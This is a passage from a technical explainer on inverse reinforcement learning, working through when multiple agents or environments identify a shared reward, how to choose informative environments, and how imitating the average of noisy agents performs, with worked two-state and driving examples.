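r(A,stay) − r(B,stay) = 0.470 + 0.1D₁ = 0.219 + 0.5D₂,

or 0.1D₁ − 0.5D₂ = −0.251. Together the two equations give 0.8D₁ = 0.616, so D₁ = 0.77. Staying in A therefore has an immediate advantage of 1.386 − 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69 over moving, and it pays 0.470 + 0.077 = 0.55 more than staying in B. The same calculation in B also gives staying an advantage of 0.69. These are the true rewards, up to a constant.

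The accuracy of the result depends on how accurately the analyst knows the discount factors. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the second agent has γ = 0.6, they will infer from the same data that the penalty for moving is 0.50 in A and 0.89 in B, instead of 0.69 in both. The equations still have a solution, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the two policies.

### The linear system and its rank

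The general argument works in the same way. Each agent's policy and value function determine the reward, and both agents must arrive at the same one. For every state and action,

λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a)v₁(s′) + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a)v₂(s′) + v₂(s).

Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a. Moving the unknown values to one side gives, for each action,

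(I − γ₁T₁ₐ)v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂ₐ)v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

This is a linear system of |S||A| equations in the 2|S| unknown values. It has at least one solution if the agents share a reward. The number of other solutions depends on which pairs (w₁, w₂) make the left-hand side zero. One pair that always does is w₁ = 1/(1 − γ₁) and w₂ = 1/(1 − γ₂) in every state. Adding 1 to every reward raises the agents' values by these amounts, which are 10 for the first agent in the example and 2 for the second.

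Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if

(I − γ₁T₁ₐ)w₁ = (I − γ₂T₂ₐ)w₂ for every action a

implies that w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side of the equation is a potential shaping in one of the environments. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, apart from a constant, is a shaping in both environments at once. When it holds, the system determines v₁ up to a constant, and the single-agent formula then turns v₁ into the reward.

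It is hard to check this definition directly, because it quantifies over all functions. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues replace it with a calculation. They stack the blocks (I − γ₁T₁ₐ) and (I − γ₂T₂ₐ) for all actions into one matrix with 2|S| columns, and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

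rank = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix cannot have full rank 2|S|, because a constant can always be added to the reward. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the reward is determined up to that constant. If the rank is lower, some other pair (w₁, w₂) solves the equations and changes the reward by more than a constant. The two conditions are equivalent because w₂ must be constant whenever w₁ is. The matrix does not contain the agents' policies, so an analyst can run the test before observing any agent.

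If the environments differ only in the discount factor, the test becomes simpler. Subtracting the equations for any two actions a and b gives (Tₐ − T_b)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) = 0. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others has rank |S| − 1. In the two-state environment, the matrix for staying minus the matrix for moving has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, which equals |S| − 1, so any two different discount factors identify the reward up to a constant. The same rank condition determines whether a single agent is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

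The condition often holds in practice. Cao and colleagues simulated an environment with 10 states and 5 actions. With a single agent at γ = 0.95, their fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. After they added an agent with γ = 0.25, all six runs of the fitting procedure recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions from 100 random seeds and found a rank of 35 = 2 × 18 − 1 every time. They also tested a grid of 100 squares where each move ends in a random neighbouring square with probability α. The reward could be identified from agents at α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, and also from agents with two different discount factors at the same α.

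The system has more equations than its rank, so the extra equations can be used to test whether the agents share a reward. The two-state example has four equations and a rank of three, which leaves one check. Between the two agents, the log-odds of staying must rise in B by exactly as much as they fall in A. They fall in A from 1.386 to 1.021 and rise in B from 0 to 0.365, so a common reward can explain both policies. If the second agent had stayed in B 70% of the time, no common reward could explain both. With 18 states and 5 actions there are 55 checks, and agents whose rewards differ will usually fail some of them.

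Each additional agent adds |S| unknown values and |S||A| equations, so n agents identify the reward when the rank reaches n|S| − 1. An additional agent can help identify the reward even when it differs from the others only in its discount factor. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions where no two discount factors identify the reward, but any three do.

The analyst can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. This adds d unknowns (the weights) and |S||A| equations. If some combination of the features is constant, the rank must be 2|S| + d − 1, and the constant remains free. Otherwise, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the weights exactly.

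### Environments that are nearly alike

Even when the system has the rank needed to identify the reward, the reward can be hard to estimate accurately. Suppose the second agent in the two-state environment has γ = 0.85 instead of 0.5. The reward is still identifiable, but the two equations for D₁ and D₂ are nearly the same. An error of 0.01 on the right-hand side of the equation that compares staying in A with staying in B changes D₁ by 0.17, compared with 0.0125 when γ = 0.5. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest. (A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a vector in a particular direction. The smallest is always zero here, because of the constant.) This ratio is 7.5 when the second discount factor is 0.5 and about 70 when it is 0.85.

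The rank test has a further weakness when the transition probabilities are themselves estimates. Small random errors tend to raise the rank of a deficient matrix, so the estimated environments may pass a test that the true ones fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for a margin. If the error in each transition matrix is at most ε in spectral norm, meaning that it stretches no vector by more than a factor of ε, the true environments pass whenever the second smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix satisfies

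σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-state example, σ is 0.33 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, so errors of up to 0.18 are tolerable. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, σ drops to 0.038 and the largest tolerable error to 0.021. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observed transitions, the second case needs roughly 75 times as many transitions.

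*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem geometrically, for agents with different transition probabilities. The shapings of each environment form a linear subspace, and the principal angles between two such subspaces generalise the angle between two lines or planes. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a shaping in every environment. If the transition probabilities are close, all the other angles are small. When an analyst learns from two experts, the second angle controls the error in new environments, and the reward transfers better when this angle is larger.

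The two-state environment has only two angles. If γ stays at 0.9 and moves fail half the time in the second environment, the setup passes the rank test, but the second angle is only 2.7°. If the second environment instead reverses the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" leaves it in place, the angle is 84°. The reversed environment therefore separates the agent's liking for a place from its liking for an action much more clearly.

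### What no number of agents can reveal

On the toy road, a driver's choice of lane doesn't affect whether the road is wet. Suppose we add 1 to every driver's reward for each step on a wet road. The total bonus a driver collects depends only on the weather, so no driver changes lanes because of it. The same is true on roads with more rain and for drivers with other discount factors. We therefore can't tell whether drivers like or hate wet roads, however many drivers we observe.

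Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward isn't identifiable, even up to a constant, from any number of agents when the state contains a variable that depends only on its own previous value, which economists call exogenous. This holds even if the variable influences everything else and behaves differently in each environment, because a different constant can be added to the reward for each value of the variable without changing the agents' behavior. The result rules out full identification in many settings that economists care about, such as firms facing random demand or investors facing market prices. An environment in which agents control the variable would help. For example, drivers who can choose when to travel would reveal whether they avoid rain.

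In the model of a firm's investment, assuming three known features identifies the reward exactly, but without that assumption much of the reward remains ambiguous. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, each with 20 levels, for a total of 400 states. The firm chooses how much to invest, while productivity changes at random. Rolland and colleagues combined two environments that differ only in the volatility of productivity, 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The matrix had a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. This leaves 248 free directions in the reward, and the separate constants for the productivity levels account for only 20 of them. The rest probably arise because the two environments are so similar.

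The three features are the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Including them brought the rank to 803, the value needed to identify the weights exactly (2 × 400 + 3). The features in this simulation were correct by construction, but an analyst who left out something the firm cares about could get an equally high rank and the wrong weights.

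### Good policies from an unidentified reward

An unknown bonus for rain doesn't matter to a carmaker whose cars can't choose the weather. More generally, a reward that the data don't identify will still produce the best policy in a new environment if all the remaining ambiguity is invisible there as well. Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank condition. Let M be the matrix for the two observed environments, and let M′ be the larger matrix that also includes the new one. Every reward that fits both observed agents gives the best policy in the new environment exactly when

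rank M′ − rank M = |S|.

The new environment adds |S| unknown values. If the rank also rises by |S|, the number of free directions stays the same, so observing an agent in the new environment would rule out no further rewards. If the rank rises by more, some rewards that fit the two observed agents will produce a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares with four wind directions, which gives 400 states. After each move, the wind pushes the agent one more square. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never identifiable. Adding experts who faced different wind patterns reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert, and further experts made no difference. The reward recovered from four experts gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the limit is four because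 there are four wind directions. In the investment model, two firms were enough to predict behaviour at a volatility of 0.6, 15 times the higher of the two observed values, even though 248 dimensions of the reward remained undetermined.

The environment can also stay the same while the agent's patience, set by its discount factor, changes. Behaviour at two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any other if the effects of at least one action commute with those of every other action, as when going up and then left leads to the same square as going left and then up. Moves on a grid don't quite commute because the edges block some of them, but transfer to a new discount factor still worked on the windy grid, so the condition isn't necessary.

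Often the analyst has demonstrations from only one environment and has to fix the reward by a normalisation, such as the economists' anchor action. Hao and colleagues study this case. The obvious procedure is to estimate the normalised reward first and then compute a policy for the new environment as if the estimate were exact. They show that solving both environments' equations jointly gives the same answer with unlimited data, but removes the first-order effect of errors in the source equations. Neither procedure can correct a false normalisation, such as the one that leads to a prediction of 97% instead of 74% for the less patient agent in the two-state example.

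### Choosing which environments to observe

So far the analyst has taken the environments as given. Someone who can build them, such as a psychologist who designs mazes or an engineer with a driving simulator, can choose the ones that reveal the most about the reward.

Amin and Singh consider agents that always take a best action and have rewards on d states. Such an agent's choices give only inequalities, so two environments are rarely enough. If the analyst can set the transitions at will, however, about log(d/ε) environments identify every reward to within ε, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The procedure has two stages:

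1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in its state and moving to the partner. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads for good to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α for each state after each answer.

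If a state is worth 1/3, the agent accepts the gamble at α = 0.5, where it is worth 0.5, but rejects it at α = 0.75, where it is worth 0.25. An observer can infer from these two choices that the state's reward lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and each further gamble halves the interval. One environment can hold the gambles for all the states, so the number of environments needed grows slowly with d.

Few experimenters have this much control. When the analyst can only choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: pick the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible set of rewards, observe the agent, and repeat. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction using n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. In the simulated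 mazes where a single environment had left an error of more than 5, the greedy rule reduced the largest error on any square to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two random selection methods still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the greedy rule reached after 16.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. The learner acts for a person in one task after another, and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. Amin et al. prove a lower bound on the total number of surprises, and an upper bound that requires no assumptions about the tasks. The learner may never identify the reward, because the tasks may never expose some of its errors, but those errors cause no surprises. The paper also gives identification guarantees for a learner that can choose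 the reward of each task but not the environment.

Both of these papers assume that the person or agent always acts optimally. Villin and colleagues return to entropy-regularised agents with linear rewards and a known temperature. In each of n rounds, their learner picks an environment from a finite set and sees m trajectories from an expert there. The aim is to minimise the largest loss over the set.

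#### Measuring what an environment reveals

The method relies on an information matrix for each environment P,

H_P(w) = ∇²V*_P(w),

where V*_P(w) is the optimal value in P, including the bonus for randomness, for an agent with weights w. The first derivative of this value is the vector of feature expectations, so the matrix measures how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to a change in its weights. In a direction where H_P is large, a few trajectories determine the weights well. It is zero for changes that behaviour in P hides, such as potential shaping.

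For a single choice between two lanes, the matrix is H = p(1 − p)δδᵀ/λ, where δ is the fast lane's features minus the slow lane's and p is the probability of choosing the fast lane. Per step, the differences in speed, comfort and safety are δ = (0.4, −0.5, −0.3) on the dry road and δ = (0.4, −0.8, −0.6) on the wet road. Each surface gives information about Ann's three weights in only one direction, so the two together give none about the direction (1, 2, −2), which is at right angles to both vectors. Ann's weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the alternative (0.65, 0.3, 0.1) therefore lead to the same lane frequencies on both surfaces. Another thousand trips on these surfaces would not help to tell the two sets of weights apart, but trips on a road where the fast lane is quicker and less comfortable but just as safe would help.

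The learner adds up the information matrices of all the rounds so far to get H_k. The information gain of an environment P is the largest value of

uᵀH_P u / uᵀH_k u

over the directions u that the set of environments can reveal. It is high when P depends on weights that the earlier rounds barely touched. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in P is at most this gain multiplied by a factor that reflects the remaining statistical uncertainty. The environment with the highest gain is therefore both the one where the current estimate may do worst and the one from which the learner has most to learn.

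This suggests always choosing the environment with the highest gain, but computing the gain requires the true weights. The algorithm therefore has two phases. In the warm-up, the learner goes through all the environments in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable. In the active phase, it uses the estimate to compute the gains and picks the environment with the highest gain each time.

Up to logarithmic factors, the worst loss over the set then falls in proportion to d* d_U/(nm). Here nm is the total number of trajectories, d_U is the number of independent directions that the set can reveal, and d* is an effective dimension that grows when the expert's features are noisy relative to the information they carry. The guarantee requires that the warm-up uses at most half the budget and that m isn't too large. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment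 outside the set has an additional error from directions that none of the observed environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this error.

#### Results in simulation

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. In some sets, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while in others, some environments were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen.

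| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Every environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.151 | 0.200 |

In the evenly diverse set, most of the benefit comes from using several environments, and choosing among them adds little. The choice matters in the uneven set, where taking every environment in turn uses many demonstrations on near-duplicates. IRL in one fixed environment did worse than plain copying in both sets, so a reward learned from a single environment doesn't always transfer better than the behaviour itself.

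The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. It also worsened the results on sets of 100 small mazes with three rewarding goal squares. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, it took about 60 trajectories to catch up. In all these tests, the simulated experts followed exactly the decision rule and temperature that the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues prove that a wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed temperature.

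The active rule often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

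## Learning from the average of agents with noisy weights

Two agents in different environments can reveal their reward if they share exactly the same one. Real drivers rarely do, and when their rewards differ, the equations that would identify a common reward usually have no solution. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore imitate the average agent to find a policy that earns a high reward under the common weights w*, without trying to recover w* itself.

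### The model and the comparison with grammar

Like-minded agents have weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, and each follows a policy πᵢ that is optimal for its own weights. All n agents face the same environment. The analyst knows this environment and sees one trajectory τᵢ of L steps from each agent. Some of the results also assume that no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value and that w* has length at most 1. The features must capture everything the agents care about, and Noothigattu and colleagues compare them to all the layers of a neural network except the last.

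One motive for the model is to give an AI system the values of a society instead of one person's, which makes sense only if the society has shared values. Noothigattu and colleagues borrow an argument for shared values from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral rules with grammar in 1971. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that competent speakers have grammatical principles in mind but depart from them because of "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors". Rawls suggested that people also share a moral grammar, which their behaviour only approximates. In the model, w* represents that grammar and ηᵢ represents whatever makes person i depart from it.

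The analogy is loose, because Chomsky's distractions interfere with what a speaker does, whereas the agents in the model act perfectly on distorted weights. The analyst sees only one trajectory per agent, so the distortion could be permanent or last for a single trip. But a driver who loses concentration halfway through a trip doesn't fit the model, and whether the model fits people at all is a separate question. Noothigattu and colleagues also warn that if a group's values don't centre on a reasonable moral system, a machine that learns from the group may behave badly.

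Other methods keep the agents' rewards separate. The clustering method of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also infers hard constraints that all the agents share. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a separate reward for each of many tasks from a few shared components. It assumes that in every state a known weighted average of the rewards equals a known number, which is a looser version of the economists' anchor action. Noothigattu and colleagues don't need to sort the agents, because they can judge a policy learned from all of them by the common vector w*.

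### Why matching the average is enough

Suppose the common weights w* are Ann's, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and ten drivers use the dry road. Seven keep to the fast lane and three to the slow lane. On average they collect 8.8 of speed, 5.5 of comfort and 5.9 of safety. A car that takes the fast lane on 70% of its trips and the slow lane on the rest has the same feature expectations. Its value under w* is 0.6 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 5.9 = 7.56, which is also the average value of the ten drivers' policies, 0.7 × 7.8 + 0.3 × 7.0. The two values would be equal for any w*, so the carmaker can do as well as the average driver without knowing w*.

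The general argument compares the car with the uniform mixture πᵤ, the policy that picks one of the n agents at random and follows that agent's policy throughout. The single draw at the start matters. A car that picked a new driver to copy at every junction might set off around one side of a lake, turn back, and never arrive. With one draw per trajectory, as Abbeel and Ng point out, the feature expectations of a mixture are simply the average of those of its parts:

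μ(πᵤ) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ(πᵢ).

The analyst doesn't know the μ(πᵢ), but can add up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory to get φ(τᵢ). A policy π̃ is said to ε-match the trajectories if

‖μ(π̃) − (1/n) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)‖₂ ≤ ε.

Since w* has length at most 1, the value of such a policy under w* differs from the average value of the trajectories by at most ε.

Matching feature expectations doesn't determine the reward weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many different weight vectors generally lead to policies with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. Matching also ensures similar performance only on the part of the reward that the features measure. If the true reward contains something else, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount of reward that the features miss in any state.

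### Two algorithms that match

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning builds a matching policy out of optimal policies for trial weights. Noothigattu and colleagues run it with the average of all the agents' trajectories as the target:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the target beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
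3. If the margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for that weight vector, add it to the collection and return to step 2.
4. Mix the collected policies so that their average features come as close to the target as possible.

The margin in step 2 equals the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, so a small margin means that some mixture is close enough. Abbeel and Ng prove that every new policy shortens this distance by at least a fixed factor while the distance exceeds ε. The algorithm takes at most on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) · ln(d/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, and the final mixture needs at most d + 1 policies.

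If the algorithm starts with the slow lane on the dry road, the target differs from it by (2.8, −3.5, −2.1), so the algorithm tries weights in that direction, (0.57, −0.71, −0.42). The best policy for these weights is the fast lane. The target lies 70% of the way from the slow lane to the fast one, so the algorithm stops and returns the mixture of the two that matches the target. But these weights describe a driver who dislikes comfort and safety, and none of the actual drivers needs to have such weights.

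In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the learned weights mostly made sense. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, collisions received a weight of 0.234. But collisions also received a slightly positive weight (0.009) when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, although the driver wasn't trying to hit them.

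Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also matches features. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the right average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours some trajectories over others only as far as matching requires. In a deterministic environment it has the form

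P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. Write φ̄ for the average features of the recorded trajectories. Their average log-likelihood is w·φ̄ − log Z(w), and its gradient is φ̄ minus the feature average that the model predicts. The gradient is zero at the maximum, so the most likely weights are also those whose predictions match the data.

If each trip counts as one choice of lane, the odds of the fast lane on the dry road are exp(w·(4, −5, −3)). Seven in ten drivers take the fast lane, so matching them requires w·(4, −5, −3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Ann's weights come close, with 0.80, but so do the weights (0.21, 0, 0), which put no value on comfort or safety. The fitted model also wrongly represents the drivers as a single driver who wavers between the lanes, when each of the ten always keeps to one lane. This error doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends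 only on the features.

When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour, so the features match only approximately. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis removed this limitation with maximum causal entropy, a version of the method that builds the transition probabilities into the optimisation.

Ziebart and colleagues pooled data from many drivers long before there was a theory of like-minded agents. They collected 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted one set of weights to 22 features of their routes, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected time. One set of weights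 can therefore predict a group of drivers fairly well, but the test didn't measure how good the routes were by a standard common to the drivers.

### How many agents the guarantee needs

The recorded trajectories are only a sample of what the agents do, and they stop after L steps. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a policy which (ε/3)-matches them has a value within ε of the uniform mixture's under w*, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

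n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²) and L ≥ log(3√d / ((1−γ)ε)) / log(1/γ).

The proof splits the error into three parts and bounds each by ε/3. The mismatch between the policy and the trajectories contributes at most ε/3 by assumption. The steps after the recording ends contribute at most γ^L √d/(1−γ), which the condition on L keeps below ε/3. The remaining error arises because a trajectory may turn out better or worse than its agent's policy does on average. These deviations are independent between agents and have mean zero, so Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean, gives the condition on n.

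With three features, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 319,000 agents and 91 steps from each. The tolerance ε = 1 is fairly strict, because values under w* can range from about −35 to 35. Halving it quadruples the number of agents to almost 1.3 million. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the number may be large but expect that many applications will have enough data. They point to an earlier system for deciding ethical dilemmas that learned from 1.3 million people.

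These worst-case figures are higher than necessary because the proof lets the deviations vary over twice their true range. Correcting this reduces 319,000 to about 80,000. Abbeel and Ng's bound for a single expert gives about 11,500 trajectories at the same values, under somewhat different limits on the features and weights. In their experiments on a 128 × 128 grid, a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance.

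The number of agents needed also depends on how random the environment and the agents' choices are. If every trajectory started in the same place, the transitions were deterministic and the agents never randomised, one recording would give an agent's feature expectations exactly, apart from the part after the recording ends. Ten drivers would then be enough to match the mixture of those ten. The theorem holds for any weights w₁, …, wₙ, including those of agents with opposite goals, whose average policy may be worthless, so the noise model matters only for judging how good the mixture is.

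### How much the average loses

Noise in the weights could in principle do a great deal of damage, because a small change in an agent's weights can switch it to a completely different policy. The reason it doesn't is that an agent switches only when its own weights favour the new policy. Let π* be the best policy under w*. Replacing w* by wᵢ − ηᵢ splits agent i's loss into two parts:

R_w*(π*) − R_w*(πᵢ) = [R_wᵢ(π*) − R_wᵢ(πᵢ)] + ηᵢ·(μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*)).

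The bracket can't be positive, because πᵢ is optimal for wᵢ. The loss is therefore at most ηᵢ·(μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*)), which is linear in the noise.

On the wet road, again with Ann's weights as w*, Ben's weights are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), so his noise is (0.3, −0.15, −0.15). He takes the fast lane, although the slow one is better under w*. The fast lane's features minus the slow lane's are (4, −8, −6), so the bound on his loss is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.3. His actual loss is only 0.4. The bound ignores how much better the fast lane is under Ben's own weights, which accounts for the other 2.9.

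To get a bound that holds in every environment, replace the product by the length of ηᵢ times the length of the feature difference. Each feature's discounted total lies between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), so the feature difference has length at most 2√d/(1−γ). If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected length of ηᵢ is at most σ√d. Averaging over the agents gives

E[R_w*(πᵤ)] ≥ R_w*(π*) − 2dσ/(1−γ).

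Noothigattu and colleagues state a more complicated bound for a broader class of noise whose extreme values are rare. The short derivation doesn't need that condition and works for any noise with a finite mean square, if σ² is the average squared noise per weight. The noise needn't have a mean of zero either. If all drivers overrate speed by the same amount, the shared error counts towards σ, and observing more drivers won't cancel it.

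With three features, γ = 0.95 and noise of σ = 0.1, the bound on the expected loss is 12. The limits on features and weights already keep the loss from exceeding about 69, so the bound is uninformative once σ reaches 0.58, where it passes that value.

### Why more agents don't close the gap

The number of agents doesn't appear in the bound on the loss. Suppose again that w* is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 affects each weight. On the wet road, about 36% of drivers will then prefer the fast lane and lose 0.4 each. The mixture loses about 0.14 on average. With a million drivers, the share in the fast lane will be very close to 36%, and the mixture's loss will be very close to 0.14. More data makes the average more precise without making it any better. (A carmaker could avoid the loss here by copying the majority, but whether some method can beat the mixture in general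 is a harder question.)

The loss can also reach the bound, up to a constant factor. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an environment with one state and d features in which w* puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on all the others. One action scores only on the first feature. For every subset of the remaining features, another action scores 1 on exactly those features. All of these subset actions are worthless under w*. But each agent's noise gives about half of the worthless features small positive weights, and one action scores on exactly that half, so the small errors add up when the agent evaluates that action.

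The details need a small correction, because Noothigattu and colleagues set the good action's score too high, at dσ/2. An agent values its favourite subset at only about 0.4σ per feature, which is the average of the noise when negative values count as zero. When d is large, almost every agent would therefore choose correctly. A score of dσ/4 repairs the argument. With 100 features and σ = 0.01, the good action is then worth 0.25 per step, while a typical agent values its favourite subset at 0.39. About 99% of agents choose a worthless action, compared with about 4% at the original score. The mixture loses nearly all of the available reward, and this loss is about an eighth of what the upper bound allows. In the worst case, the loss must therefore grow in proportion to dσ, although few real environments offer a separate action for every combination of features that someone might overrate.

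### Two simulated grids

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the average on two 10 × 10 grids. The agent can move in four directions, 5% of its moves go in a wrong direction, and γ is 0.95.

In *Grab a Milk*, the agent crosses a room to reach a bottle of milk. On the way it can soothe five crying babies, but it disturbs eleven quiet ones if it passes them. The first feature is −1 for every square except the one with the milk, where it is 5. Two more features mark the crying and the quiet babies, and the common weights are (1, 0.5, −0.5). In *Sailing*, a boat moves around a grid where each square has ten random features, and the common weights are also random, between −1 and 1.

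For each level of Gaussian noise, the researchers generated 50 agents and recorded 30 steps from each. They ran apprenticeship learning on the recordings and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The rewards of the learned policy and the uniform mixture were so similar that their curves lie on top of each other. The mixture earned the following under the common weights:

| Grid | Noise σ = 0.5 | Noise σ = 1.0 |
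|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 14.27 | 9.84 |
| Grab a Milk | 3.93 | 0.39 |

The optimal policy's reward doesn't depend on the noise, so at σ = 1 the mixture must fall short of it by at least 4.4 in Sailing and 3.5 in Grab a Milk. Noothigattu and colleagues plot the optimal reward without stating its value, but we can estimate it roughly. With no noise, every agent is optimal, so the mixture earns the optimal reward. They report that the mixture's reward falls approximately linearly as σ increases to 1. Extending that line back to zero noise gives an optimal reward of about 18.7 in Sailing and 7.5 in Grab a Milk. These values may be a little high, because very small noise rarely changes what an agent does. By this estimate, the mixture loses 4.4 at σ = 0.5 and 8.9 at σ = 1 in Sailing, and 3.5 and 7.1 in Grab a Milk.

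These losses are large, but so is the noise. At σ = 0.5, its standard deviation equals the weight on crying babies, so about 16% of agents prefer to avoid them. At σ = 1, about 16% of agents have a negative weight on the first feature, so they are rewarded for every step and penalized for reaching the milk. These agents probably account for much of the fall between the two noise levels.

These results are far better than the theorems guarantee. The general bound allows a loss of 200 in Sailing at σ = 0.5, about 45 times the estimated loss. The sample bound requires 319,000 agents with three features, as in Grab a Milk, and the experiment used 50. The comparison of agent numbers is less clear-cut, because both grids exceed the limits in the sample theorem: the milk square has a feature of 5, and the common weights in Sailing are typically longer than 1. The curves are also averages over 50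 repetitions, in which lucky and unlucky samples partly cancel, while the theorem guarantees a small error in almost every run.

The gap stops widening once the noise reaches around σ = 10, where the common weights hardly affect an agent's reward. In Sailing, the mixture is then about as good as moving at random. In Grab a Milk, it still does considerably better than random movement, which Noothigattu and colleagues attribute to the structure of the environment.

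## Whether the common weights can be recovered from noisy agents

A car that imitates the average driver on the wet road takes the fast lane, which is the worse one, about 36% of the time. An analyst who knows how the noise around the common weights w* is distributed can instead use the share of drivers in the fast lane to infer which lane is better under w*, and by how much. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on each weight, the noise in a driver's comparison of the two lanes has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(4² + 8² + 6²) ≈ 1.08. A normal variable with that standard deviation is positive 36% of the time only if its mean is about −0.4, so the slow lane's reward under w* is higher by about 0.4.

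With more than two options, it isn't obvious that the common weights can be recovered. Noothigattu and colleagues published a proof that they sometimes can't be, however many agents the analyst observes. The proof contains a mistake, and the claim is false for Gaussian noise, though it is true for some other kinds of noise. An analyst who doesn't know the noise distribution faces a separate problem.

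### The claim that nothing beats the mixture

Let P(w*) be the distribution of policies in a population with common weights w*. An analyst with unlimited agents and endless trajectories would know P(w*) exactly. The non-identifiability lemma of Noothigattu and colleagues covers noise drawn independently for each agent and each weight from a single continuous distribution. According to the lemma, for every such distribution there is an environment in which two weight vectors have different optimal policies but the same P. Noothigattu and colleagues call the result surprising and say they spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

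They use the lemma to derive a theorem, which is supposed to show that for every continuous noise distribution there is an environment in which any algorithm that turns P(w*) into a policy does no better than the uniform mixture for at least one w*, while the mixture itself is suboptimal. This was their main reason for aiming only to match the average agent.

The proof starts from an environment with one state, three actions and two features:

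| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | −δ/2 |
| c | −δ/2 | 1 |

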